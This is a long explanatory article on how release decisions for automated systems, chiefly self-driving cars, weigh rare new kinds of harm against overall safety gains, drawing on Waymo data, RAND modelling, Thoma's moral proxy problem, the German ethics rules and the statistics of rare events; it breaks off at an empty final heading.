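# Weighing rare new harms against overall benefit when releasing automated systems

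## What a release decision is and what netting means

Automated systems take over tasks that people otherwise do, such as driving a car. A system can cause less total harm than people do and still cause a few harms that people almost never caused. Those who decide whether to release it must then decide whether they may subtract the new harms from the overall gain and go by what remains. Self-driving cars supply most of the evidence because they already carry passengers without a human driver in a number of cities and because road crashes are recorded. General-purpose AI models raise the same problem, but their harms are harder to count.

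In a simplified, invented example, human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in one country. An automated driving system that replaced them all would cause 500 deaths a year of familiar kinds, such as those from collisions at junctions, and another 50 of a kind that human drivers almost never cause. Total deaths would fall to 550 a year, a net gain of 450 lives.

### The decision and the baseline

A release decision is the choice to deploy, hold back, restrict or withdraw a system or a new version of it. It is seldom a simple yes or no. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, approves a release. A safety board approves one configuration of hardware and software for one deployment and sets the terms of that deployment: the conditions in which the cars may drive (dense fog,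 for instance), how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may cover and how to divide those miles among cities. The cap on miles limits how much harm an undetected fault can do. Staff keep monitoring the cars after launch and can suspend all or part of the service.

Developers of general-purpose models have a similar range of options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "deployment decision" for releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service. A developer can release a model gradually, or give customers access to it only through the developer's own servers. It can also restrict the model to its own staff, though outsiders know far less about how developers make that decision. The authorities in the invented country could likewise admit the system to one city for a year, or to only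 some roads. Each option has its own expected number of deaths, so comparing only full release with no release leaves out the other options.

The baseline is the harm that would occur without the system. The US environmental regulator's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) define the term as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve" without the proposed rule. An analyst models the world with and without the rule and takes the difference. Because the baseline is a forecast, last year's figures may be the wrong ones to use. If older cars in the invented country are being replaced by cars with better brakes, human drivers might cause 800 deaths a year by the time the automated system arrives. The gain would then be 250 lives a year, even though the automated system had not changed.

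Building a fair baseline for driving takes a lot of work. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a comparison between a new automated car, driving on empty city streets in fair weather, and the average human driver, whose car is twelve years old and who also drives on snow, at twilight and on dangerous secondary roads, sometimes drunk. Most of the difference in crash rates could come from the roads and the vehicle. In Pennsylvania, type of road alone accounts for roughly a fivefold difference in deaths per mile. Koopman and Widen also invent an automated fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, where the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking and the computer driver is slightly worse than a person. That fleet would have fewer deaths than the existing fleet of older cars, but more than if people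 drove the same new cars with the same automatic braking.

Some laws hold automated vehicles to the standard of a better-than-average driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines, requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Without automated vehicles, drunk and inattentive people would still be driving, so the standard doesn't describe what would happen if the system were not released. If careful and competent drivers would cause 520 deaths in the invented country, the system, which would cause 550, fails the standard even though it would cause 450 fewer deaths than the country's current drivers.

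Waymo publishes a comparison of this kind for its own cars. Its analysts build a human benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the cities where it operates, excluding freeways, and adjust for where in each city its cars drive most. For injury crashes, they also correct for the roughly 32% that are not reported to police. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the benchmark implies, a reduction of 95%. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The 58 is an estimate, not a count like the three, so any figure for harms prevented is subject to the uncertainty in the benchmark.

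### Categories, expected values and the sum

A harm category is a group of harms that share a cause, victim or circumstance. Waymo sorts its crashes into eleven types, some by circumstance (two vehicles meeting at an intersection) and some by victim (pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists). The reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The overall reduction of 82% is an average over categories with very large reductions and others with moderate ones.

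A novel harm is one in a category that was absent or negligible in the baseline. Whether analysts find one depends on how finely they categorize harms. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that puts out traffic signals and confuses hundreds of automated cars at once. An analyst who files the resulting crashes under "intersection" will find nothing new, but grouping them by cause reveals a category with almost no human counterpart. Harms can be new in respects other than cause, but the 50 deaths in the invented country count as novel simply because human drivers hardly ever cause deaths of that kind.

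Both the 500 and the 50 are forecasts, and a forecast of this sort usually condenses a probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. The expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance of a software fault that kills 500 people and a 90% chance that the fault does not occur and nobody dies of it. The expected number of deaths is

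0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 0 = 50.

No single year brings 50 deaths. The figure is what the yearly toll would average over a very long run of years.

Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), risk analysts began to call an expected value "risk" only with a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, and this is now the word's standard technical meaning in many fields, with severity often measured in deaths. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) applies the calculation to a single manoeuvre by an automated car, multiplying the magnitude of each outcome by its likelihood, adding up the products for each alternative, and comparing the totals. A release decision involves the same arithmetic for a whole fleet.

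Netting means subtracting the harms a system causes from the harms it prevents and deciding on the balance. Written out over harm categories, the balance is

N = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Bᵢ − Sᵢ)

Here N is the net benefit over some fixed period, such as a year. The letter i stands for a harm category, and Σᵢ is the instruction to add up the terms for all categories. Bᵢ is the expected harm in category i in the baseline, and Sᵢ is the expected harm in that category with the system in use. The bracket is therefore the change in expected harm, with a reduction counted as positive. The weight wᵢ fixes how much one unit of harm in category i counts compared with a unit in any other. For the invented country, with "almost never" rounded down to zero:

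| Harm category | Baseline deaths (Bᵢ) | Deaths with the system (Sᵢ) | Reduction (Bᵢ − Sᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| New kind | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |

The total is 450 only if both weights are 1, so that a death of the new kind counts as much as any other. Counting each death of the new kind three times gives 350, and counting each ten times gives zero, since 10 × 50 = 500. Equal weights may well be right, but the total of 450 depends on choosing them.

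Weights also have to make different kinds of harm comparable. An automated vehicle has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human driving would. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that engineers and regulators typically state this balance in deaths alone, which gives every other harm a weight of zero in the formula. Once the sum includes serious injuries, minor injuries and property damage, someone has to decide how much of each equals a death. Economists commonly convert harms to money, and EPA measures gains and losses by what people would pay for them or accept in compensation. Under its guidelines, the net benefit includes all effects on welfare, wanted or unwanted, but analysts should also show each source separately and describe whatever they could not quantify.

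The method is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues list the weighted sum among the established ways of combining risks, along with a rule known as "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. They doubt that either carries over easily to these models, because the harms range from losses in cyberattacks to manipulation, discrimination and physical injury, and may have no common unit.

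Even for cars, the formula is simpler than actual practice. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently add up the risks from such diverse sources in a fully quantitative way. Waymo instead assesses each release against twelve criteria, including predicted collision rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the risk of very severe crashes, and its senior staff judge the results as a set. The formula still shows what people assume when they defend a release by its overall balance, which is that a harm in one category can cancel a benefit in another at some rate of exchange.

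### What the figure of 450 leaves open

The net figure of 450 lives saved a year does not show how reliable the 50 is. The 1,000 can be based on decades of road statistics, but the 50 has to come from simulation, test drives and engineers' judgement about failures that have hardly happened yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that decision theorists speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. The failure rate of a component with a long service record is closer to the first case, and an expert's guess about a new type of component is closer to the second. Netting combines both kinds of number in one sum. If the new kind of death turned out to be ten times as common as predicted, the whole gain would vanish, and it may take a long time on the road to discover the error. Koopman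 and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the distance Waymo's cars had covered by mid-2026. A new kind of death one-twentieth as frequent, as in the invented country, would probably not have occurred at all over that distance.

The figure also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. The new fault might kill about 50 people every year, or nobody for nine years out of ten and 500 in the tenth. Both patterns have an expected value of 50 deaths a year. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently of one another, which keeps the yearly total fairly steady. When every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, one fault can make many cars fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Koopman and Widen give the example of a defective software update that causes a cluster of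 severe crashes before the company can reverse it. The deaths may also fall unevenly on people. Fifty deaths would add very little to each person's risk if they were spread over all road users, but could make road work far more dangerous if they were all among road workers.

Netting also subtracts the deaths of some people from the lives saved of others, who need not be the same sort of people, and neither group need have had any say in the exchange. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall on an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives on balance and may still be unacceptable. They add a hypothetical case in which total deaths halve but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Whether the occupants' gain can make up for the pedestrians' loss is a moral question that better crash data will not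 answer.

Finally, the authorities may be wrong, and the figure doesn't show what they could do about it. Suppose they release the system and learn after a year that the new fault kills 700 people annually, so that deaths have risen to 1,200. Withdrawing the system would stop the excess deaths from continuing, provided that enough people still owned ordinary cars and could drive them. Authorities can also reverse a release in part. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026, after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A developer that has published a model's files for anyone to download cannot reverse the release, because the copies stay on other people's computers.

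## The case for maximising expected net benefit

There is a serious argument for deciding by the net figure, even though it leaves a lot open. A death is equally bad whatever caused it. When a safer system is held back, people die whom it would have saved. Someone who decides about a very large number of separate risks can be nearly certain that the total will be close to its expected value. The authorities in the invented country should therefore choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, even if it brings 50 deaths a year of a new kind. The argument also needs the premise, which its supporters often leave unstated, that the net benefit is a gain over the right baseline.

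### Equal weights and the victims of delay

The first premise gives every death a weight of 1 in the formula for net benefit. The best reason for doing so is that unequal weights can lead authorities to reject systems that would reduce the total number of deaths. Suppose they count each death of a new kind three times. They would have to reject a system that each year prevented 140 deaths of familiar kinds and caused 50 of the new kind, since 3 × 50 = 150 is more than 140. Ninety more people would die each year than if they had released it. The authorities would owe the families of the dead an explanation of why one kind of death is three times as bad as another.

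Many people seem to hold machines to a stricter standard. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues from 2018, which found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. In the invented country, applying the hundredfold standard would mean refusing every system until it cut deaths from 1,000 a year to 10. A defender of equal weights can accept the finding and still deny that it shows how bad a death is. Public anger matters to the calculation because it has consequences, such as bans and lost sales, which count as effects of the release.

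The second premise is about people who die while a safer system waits for approval. Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety regulator, said in 2016 that the country had lost 35,200 people on its roads in a year, and that anyone waiting for a perfect car would wait a very long time. If the invented system is ready today, each year of delay leads to an average of 450 more deaths. Nobody can identify these people, even afterwards, but netting still counts them. It gives a death that the authorities fail to prevent the same weight as a death that their decision causes, which many moral philosophers would dispute.

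### The RAND estimates of what waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND, compared a policy of letting consumers use automated cars once these were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. It found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best the totals were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

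The simple model behind these results calculates deaths per year with and without automated cars, using assumptions supplied by the user. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists these inputs: how much people would drive in a future without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when automated cars arrive and how far they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can receive upgrades. The model does not predict how fast people will adopt automated cars or how fast the cars will improve.

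RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Buyers adopt the later cars faster because those cars are better from the start, but this doesn't make up for the twenty-year delay. The cars released in 2020 also improve on the road, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than human drivers, five years before any cars go on sale under the cautious policy.

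Most of the 1.1 million lives saved come from that improvement and from the spread of the cars. Cars that are 10% safer save few people at first. If there are 37,000 road deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016, and automated cars drive one mile in twenty, they would save 37,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 185 lives a year. The case for releasing early therefore depends heavily on the assumption that cars learn mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. Kalra and Groves recognised this, and found that waiting came close to breaking even only where the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible.

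The time horizon also matters. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy did better in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30. The 30-year result is reassuring only as far as the scenarios cover what might really happen, and it doesn't assign probabilities to them.

Taken at face value, the learning argument supports more than Kalra and Groves proposed. If deployment is what makes the cars safe, releasing cars that are somewhat worse than human drivers could be worthwhile despite extra deaths for a few years. Koopman and Widen describe this as a long-view utilitarian argument and object that it puts present road users at risk for the sake of future ones. The size of the future benefit also depends on how heavily one discounts it and on the chance that it never arrives. Kalra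 herself was more cautious, telling RAND that a backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry and that the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a robotics company developing automated vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. It stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

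Nine years later, events have not matched either scenario. Driverless cars arrived mainly as taxis that one company owns, monitors and can take off the road, rather than as cars that consumers buy. They also became much safer than the 10% threshold while there were still very few of them. Waymo achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes over about one ten-thousandth of the distance that Americans drive in a year. That figure covers injury crashes in a handful of cities, not deaths across a country, and Waymo's cars learned partly on public roads. Even so, at least one developer has come close to meeting the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

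The case for releasing a car is stronger when it is already much safer than a human driver than when it is barely safer. A small, closely watched fleet may be enough to make a barely safer car much safer. Mile for mile, delaying a system that prevents 80% of deaths leads to eight times as many avoidable deaths as delaying one that prevents 10%.

### Thoma's moral proxy problem

The argument so far has given an expected life saved the same value as a life saved for certain. People are often risk-averse, which means they give up some expected gain to avoid the worst outcome. For example, many people take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. This is easy to explain with money, because the first £100 may do a person more good than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply to lives, because the third life saved matters as much as the first,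 so someone who turns down a favourable gamble with lives is averse to the risk itself.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral machine, which considers only expected value, always chooses the second, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than 1. Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. She then lowers the chance of success at the second accident to 34%, which reduces the expected number saved to 1.02. Risk neutrality still requires the gamble, though it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for sure.

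Whether the machine should be this cautious depends on whom it acts for, a question Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. It might act for its user, or for the person who would have made the choice before there was a machine. Or it might act for its designer or a regulator, who decides how thousands of such machines will choose.

The rescue case looks quite different to a designer who must fix one policy for 100 such choices, where success in one does not affect the chance of success in another. The safe policy, always choosing the first accident, saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer. Thoma puts the chance of that below 0.5%; more precisely, it is about 0.04%. A designer who still insisted on the safe policy would give up about 50 lives on average to guard against a very unlikely outcome.

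In her second case, a self-driving car is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside while a car carrying two people comes up from behind in the next lane. There is a 0.3% chance that the self-driving car kills the pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car if it moves over. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for moving. Thoma suggests that many drivers would stay, to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, however, staying kills about 300 people and moving kills about 200, and the chance that moving kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

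A user may still reasonably want the cautious machine. Hardly any driver meets such a situation more than once, so no single driver will experience the average over 100,000 cases. The user has usually decided to switch the machine on, may be sitting in it, and has to live with the memory of what it did. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that only makes sense as part of a policy they didn't set. And if reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, there is a liberal case for letting them choose their own setting.

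Thoma leaves the problem open because both answers have drawbacks. Cautious machines will almost certainly result in more deaths overall. Risk-neutral machines will sometimes do what a thoughtful person in the same position would not have chosen, and using them gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

A release decision is easier to classify than the programming of a single manoeuvre, because a company's safety board or a regulator makes it for the whole fleet and is therefore already in the designer's position. To that extent, Thoma's reasoning favours deciding by expected value.

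### Why the risks have to be independent

Thoma assumes independence explicitly, and the reassurance that comes from large numbers disappears without it. Let μ be the average advantage of the gamble over the safe option in a single choice, and σ its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results scatter around their average. Over n independent choices, the total advantage averages n × μ, while its standard deviation is only √n × σ. The average therefore lies

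√n × μ / σ

standard deviations above zero, and the distance grows with n. In the rescue case μ is 0.5 lives and σ is 1.5, so after 100 choices the average is 3.3 standard deviations above zero, which is why the gamble almost never does worse.

Now suppose a single fault decides all 100 results. The gamble saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal chances. Its expected value is still 150, but it does worse than the safe option half the time, and another million choices tied to the same fault wouldn't change that.

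Even partial dependence between results can keep the gamble risky over many rescues. If ρ is the correlation between any two results (0 for independence, 1 for results that always match), the standard deviation of the total becomes σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)). With ρ = 0.1, the expected total after 100 rescues is only about one standard deviation above zero, and the gamble does worse roughly one time in six. Adding more rescues hardly helps, because however large n becomes, the expected total is never more than μ / (σ × √ρ) standard deviations above zero, which here is 1.05.

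In the invented country, the 500 familiar deaths come from thousands of separate crashes, so their total will be fairly predictable. The 50 deaths of the new kind may be an average that reflects a 10% chance of one software fault killing 500 people. More cars on the road would make such a common-cause failure worse. In that case, anyone who wants to go by expected value can no longer rely on near-certainty about the total and has to defend it as the right rule for a single large gamble.

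### Positive risk balance and its limits

Germany has turned part of this reasoning into a licensing principle. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and others, chaired by a former constitutional judge. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) contains twenty rules. Rule 2 makes a positive risk balance a condition of licensing. Rule 3 requires official licensing and monitoring, but if the balance is fundamentally positive, residual risks that technology cannot remove are no reason to keep the system off the road. Under rule 6, introducing such systems may be a social and ethical duty where they could prevent harm, which is close to the premise that delay has victims.

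A system can have a positive risk balance without offering the greatest net benefit. The invented system, with 550 deaths against 1,000, would pass even if another six months of work could cut its deaths to 300. Someone maximising expected benefit would have to compare releasing now with releasing in six months. The commission also ranks the protection of individuals above every other utilitarian consideration, so shorter journeys could not compensate for extra deaths, whereas they could in a cost-benefit analysis that converted everything to money.

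Rule 9 restricts netting more directly. In an unavoidable accident, it prohibits choosing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which at first looks like offsetting.

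The commission's explanation depends on when the choice is made and who can be identified at that point. It cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, since that would treat them as mere instruments. The commission considers a program written in advance different because nobody yet knows whom it will harm. If the program lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of those who later die. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. In an invented country of 50 million people, a citizen's average yearly chance of dying on the road would fall from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 91,000. Each citizen would have reason to accept the change if the new deaths could happen to anyone,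 but road workers might not if all the new deaths were among them.

Even where the balance is positive, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving does not treat the remaining deaths as acceptable. It compares them to a death from an airbag that inflates wrongly, which is still a wrong, though the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to prevent the death. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can only limit how many die, and asked for further study.

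### Turning the balance into an engineering target

The commission did not explain how a manufacturer should demonstrate a positive risk balance before its cars have any crash record. Engineers at BMW looked for a method in other industries and found the closest match in European drug approval. Drug companies also have limited data before approval, test in stages, and watch for rare side effects after a product goes on sale. The engineers adopted PrOACT-URL, a procedure developed in research funded by the European Medicines Agency and named after its eight steps: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs, uncertainty, risk tolerance and linked decisions. The manufacturer carries out the first six steps. The licensing authority then decides how much risk to tolerate and whether the decision fits with earlier ones. For cars, the engineers added monitoring after launch, so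 that later evidence can change the result.

One of the stated objectives is that the system must avoid more risk than it causes, which is a test of net benefit. The engineers measure this by the average distance between crashes, which changes from year to year. On German motorways, passenger cars covered between 591 million and 782 million kilometres per fatal crash, depending on the year, so two companies starting work in different years could face quite different targets for the same system. The engineers therefore average the last five years and set the target two standard deviations above that average. They recommend a further safety factor for quantities that are poorly known, such as how often unusual obstacles appear. Drug regulators sometimes apply a factor of ten for a similar reason, when data on a human dose are poor.

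The baseline includes some crashes that the system could never be in. A car limited to 130 kilometres an hour cannot crash at 180, so crashes at that speed count as prevented.

Before launch, evidence about the balance of benefits and harms comes largely from simulation. In one demonstration, BMW engineers simulated a hypothetical motorway system that drives by itself but may ask the driver to take over. Crashes fell by 31.8% overall. The risk fell by 57.3% when another car cut in ahead, but by only 11.5% when passing a motorway entrance. In a few situations the risk rose. If the driver ignores the request to take over, the car brakes to a stop in its lane, which human drivers seldom do, and other cars may run into it.

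The engineers expected such stops to be very rare and judged the overall balance positive. To combine their results, they weighted each type of conflict by how often it occurs in national crash statistics. This works for cut-ins, but the statistics contain little data on a manoeuvre that people hardly ever perform. The developer has to forecast its frequency instead, so the evidence is weakest for the harm that the system introduces.

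### Comparing like with like, and the risk subsidy

A positive net benefit means little if the baseline is wrong, and more detailed data can help correct it. Waymo's comparison left out freeways, so Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo built separate freeway benchmarks with data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. They also broke down the crash rates by severity and type.

An apparent safety gain can come mostly from the kind of road a system is used on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the quarterly crash rates that Tesla published for its own cars. The cars appeared to crash 43% less often per mile when Autopilot steered and controlled speed under the driver's supervision than when drivers had only simpler safety aids. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. When Goodall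 adjusted for road type, the reduction was 10%.

Differences in equipment can distort the comparison in the same way, as with the fleet whose whole gain came from automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Suppose that people driving the existing fleet cause 1,000 deaths a year, and that they would cause 850 if they drove new cars with automatic braking. If a computer drove the same new cars, there would be 900 deaths. The automated cars would then cause 100 fewer deaths than the existing fleet, but 50 more than the same cars driven by people.

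Someone maximising expected benefit who compared all three options would choose the braking without the computer driver, so this is not strictly an objection to the principle. The mistake is to compare only two of them and credit the automation with what the brakes achieved. The right baseline also depends on what people would otherwise do. If the automated cars are taxis whose passengers would otherwise keep driving old cars for another ten years, 1,000 is the better baseline for those years. Developers have to make such assumptions whenever they forecast a benefit. The European research project L3Pilot, for instance, assumed that 7.5% of cars in its baseline had automatic emergency braking. A higher share would have reduced the benefit it could credit to automation.

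It is less clear whether a risk subsidy has occurred on real roads. Koopman and Widen cite Goodall for the finding that early adopters' adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with an automation feature on than with it off. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% reduction Goodall reports after adjusting for freeway driving. Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages, so the two figures may reflect different adjustments, but the 11% figure is weak evidence that Autopilot itself made driving more dangerous.

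Better evidence would come from comparing the same cars on the same roads with Autopilot on and with only the other safety features active. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla used to report three crash rates: with Autopilot, with active safety features such as automatic braking but no Autopilot, and with neither. These rates were not separated by road. In January 2022 Tesla revised its past reports to give only two rates, with Autopilot and without it. The second rate mixes cars that had automatic braking with cars that did not, so readers can no longer separate the effect of Autopilot from the effect of automatic braking.

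## Estimating a rare new harm before release

Analysts can often correct a bad baseline with better data, because the miles have already been driven and the crashes recorded. No such record exists for a kind of harm that hardly anyone has suffered yet. The net benefit is therefore a well-measured gain minus a poorly measured loss, and it is little more certain than the loss. Suppose the authorities in the invented country know the 500 familiar deaths prevented each year to within 10% (450 to 550), but the 50 new deaths caused only to within a factor of ten (5 to 500). The net effect could then be anywhere from 545 lives saved a year to 50 lost. Halving the error in the familiar deaths would move each end of that range by only 25.

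The errors differ so much because large counts are more reliable than small ones. If crashes happen independently, a count of k events has a standard deviation of about √k, so chance typically moves a yearly total of 1,000 deaths by about 32, or 3%. For a count of one, the standard deviation is as large as the count. Before release, the count for a new kind of death is usually zero, and analysts have to estimate how high the true rate could still be.

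### What a clean record can rule out

Let p be the chance of a death of the new kind in any one mile, and suppose a fleet drives n miles without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

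p ≈ 3 / n

If a harm has not occurred in a given number of miles, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate at about 3 divided by that number. After 20 million miles without a death of the new kind, the bound is 3 in 20 million, or one death per 6.7 million miles. That is about eleven times the American rate for all road deaths, which is one per 74 million miles. So 20 million miles without such a death cannot rule out a fault that deadly, though few people would expect one.

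It takes 222 million failure-free miles to bring the upper bound down to the human rate for all deaths. In the invented country, the forecast for the new kind of death is one-twentieth of the human total. Confirming that forecast would take 4.4 billion miles, about sixteen times what Waymo's fleet had driven by mid-2026.

Kalra and her RAND colleague Susan Paddock did this calculation for deaths of all kinds in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people is much harder, because some deaths will occur and the developer has to distinguish two similar rates. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require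 about 11 billion miles, or 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million miles, but only after release.

Driving more miles helps even less in estimating the risk of a common-cause failure, in which one fault strikes the whole fleet. If a software fault has a 10% chance of doing so in any year, each year is one independent trial, however many miles the fleet drives. A billion miles in one year without the fault would show only that it did not strike that year, which was 90% likely anyway. It would take about 28 years without the fault to show that the yearly chance is below 10%.

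### Kinds of incident nobody has recorded

The rule of three also works only for a harm that someone has already identified. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* points out that situations too rare to appear in testing may be fairly common in total. If 50 kinds of dangerous situation each arise once per 100 million miles, a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data has a 37% chance of missing any given kind, and will miss about 18 of them on average. Together, those 18 kinds would arise about once every 5.4 million miles.

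The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this unseen remainder in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a developer has recorded 200 incidents over 20 million miles and sorted them by kind, and 12 are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is 12/200, or 6%. The reasoning is that if each incident is compared with the other 199, 12 have no match and would have been new to anyone who had seen only the others. So about 6% of incidents are new relative to a list of this length.

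Since this fleet has an incident every 100,000 miles, it should at first have an unseen kind of incident about once every 1.7 million miles. With so few one-off incidents, the true chance that an incident is of an unseen kind could easily be 3% or 10%. The estimate also doesn't cover severity, so the next unseen kind might be a scraped kerb or a fatal crash.

Good's reasoning assumes that incidents are independent and that each kind's share of the total stays constant. The developer must also record all kinds equally reliably and choose the categories without looking at the result. A developer who treats every difference in weather or street layout as a new kind will count 200 unique incidents and get an estimate of 100%.

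Software updates change the share of incidents that are of unseen kinds. If an update fixed every kind of incident on the list and did nothing else, that share would rise from 6% to 100%, although such incidents would still occur only about once every 1.7 million miles. Real updates can also introduce faults, and a list compiled under the old software gives no information about those. A developer could drive another 20 million miles with each new version, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* says that repeating full-scale road testing for every update is probably unaffordable.

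### What Waymo's record covers

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the newest comparison with human drivers, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer in which one deployed in the Waymo car.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for these figures, and a reader can work out a rough one for the three serious crashes by hand. A count of three is compatible with a true average between 0.6 and 8.8. Compared with the 58 crashes expected, that is a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is exact. Even 85% would be a very large improvement. The benchmark is probably a little low, because Waymo does not correct it for serious crashes that human drivers failed to report, and a higher benchmark would make the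 reduction larger.

The comparison is much less informative about deaths. Waymo has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The combined figure therefore still captures the harm from a system whose serious crashes are nearly all fatal. But if automated cars had far fewer serious crashes and a larger share of those killed someone, the figure would overstate the reduction in deaths. Three crashes are too few to show whether that is happening.

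Even milder crashes can be too rare in some categories to show a clear difference. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed. The benchmark implies 13, but the difference is not statistically significant. Crashes from a new fault would be hard to identify because Waymo's crash types don't distinguish causes. Waymo also pools all its software versions, so miles driven on older versions would dilute any harm that a recent version had introduced.

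The comparison leaves out some harms. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match police data. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person, but if a patient died because a stationary taxi had delayed an ambulance, no crash count would include the death.

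### Independent checks and criticism

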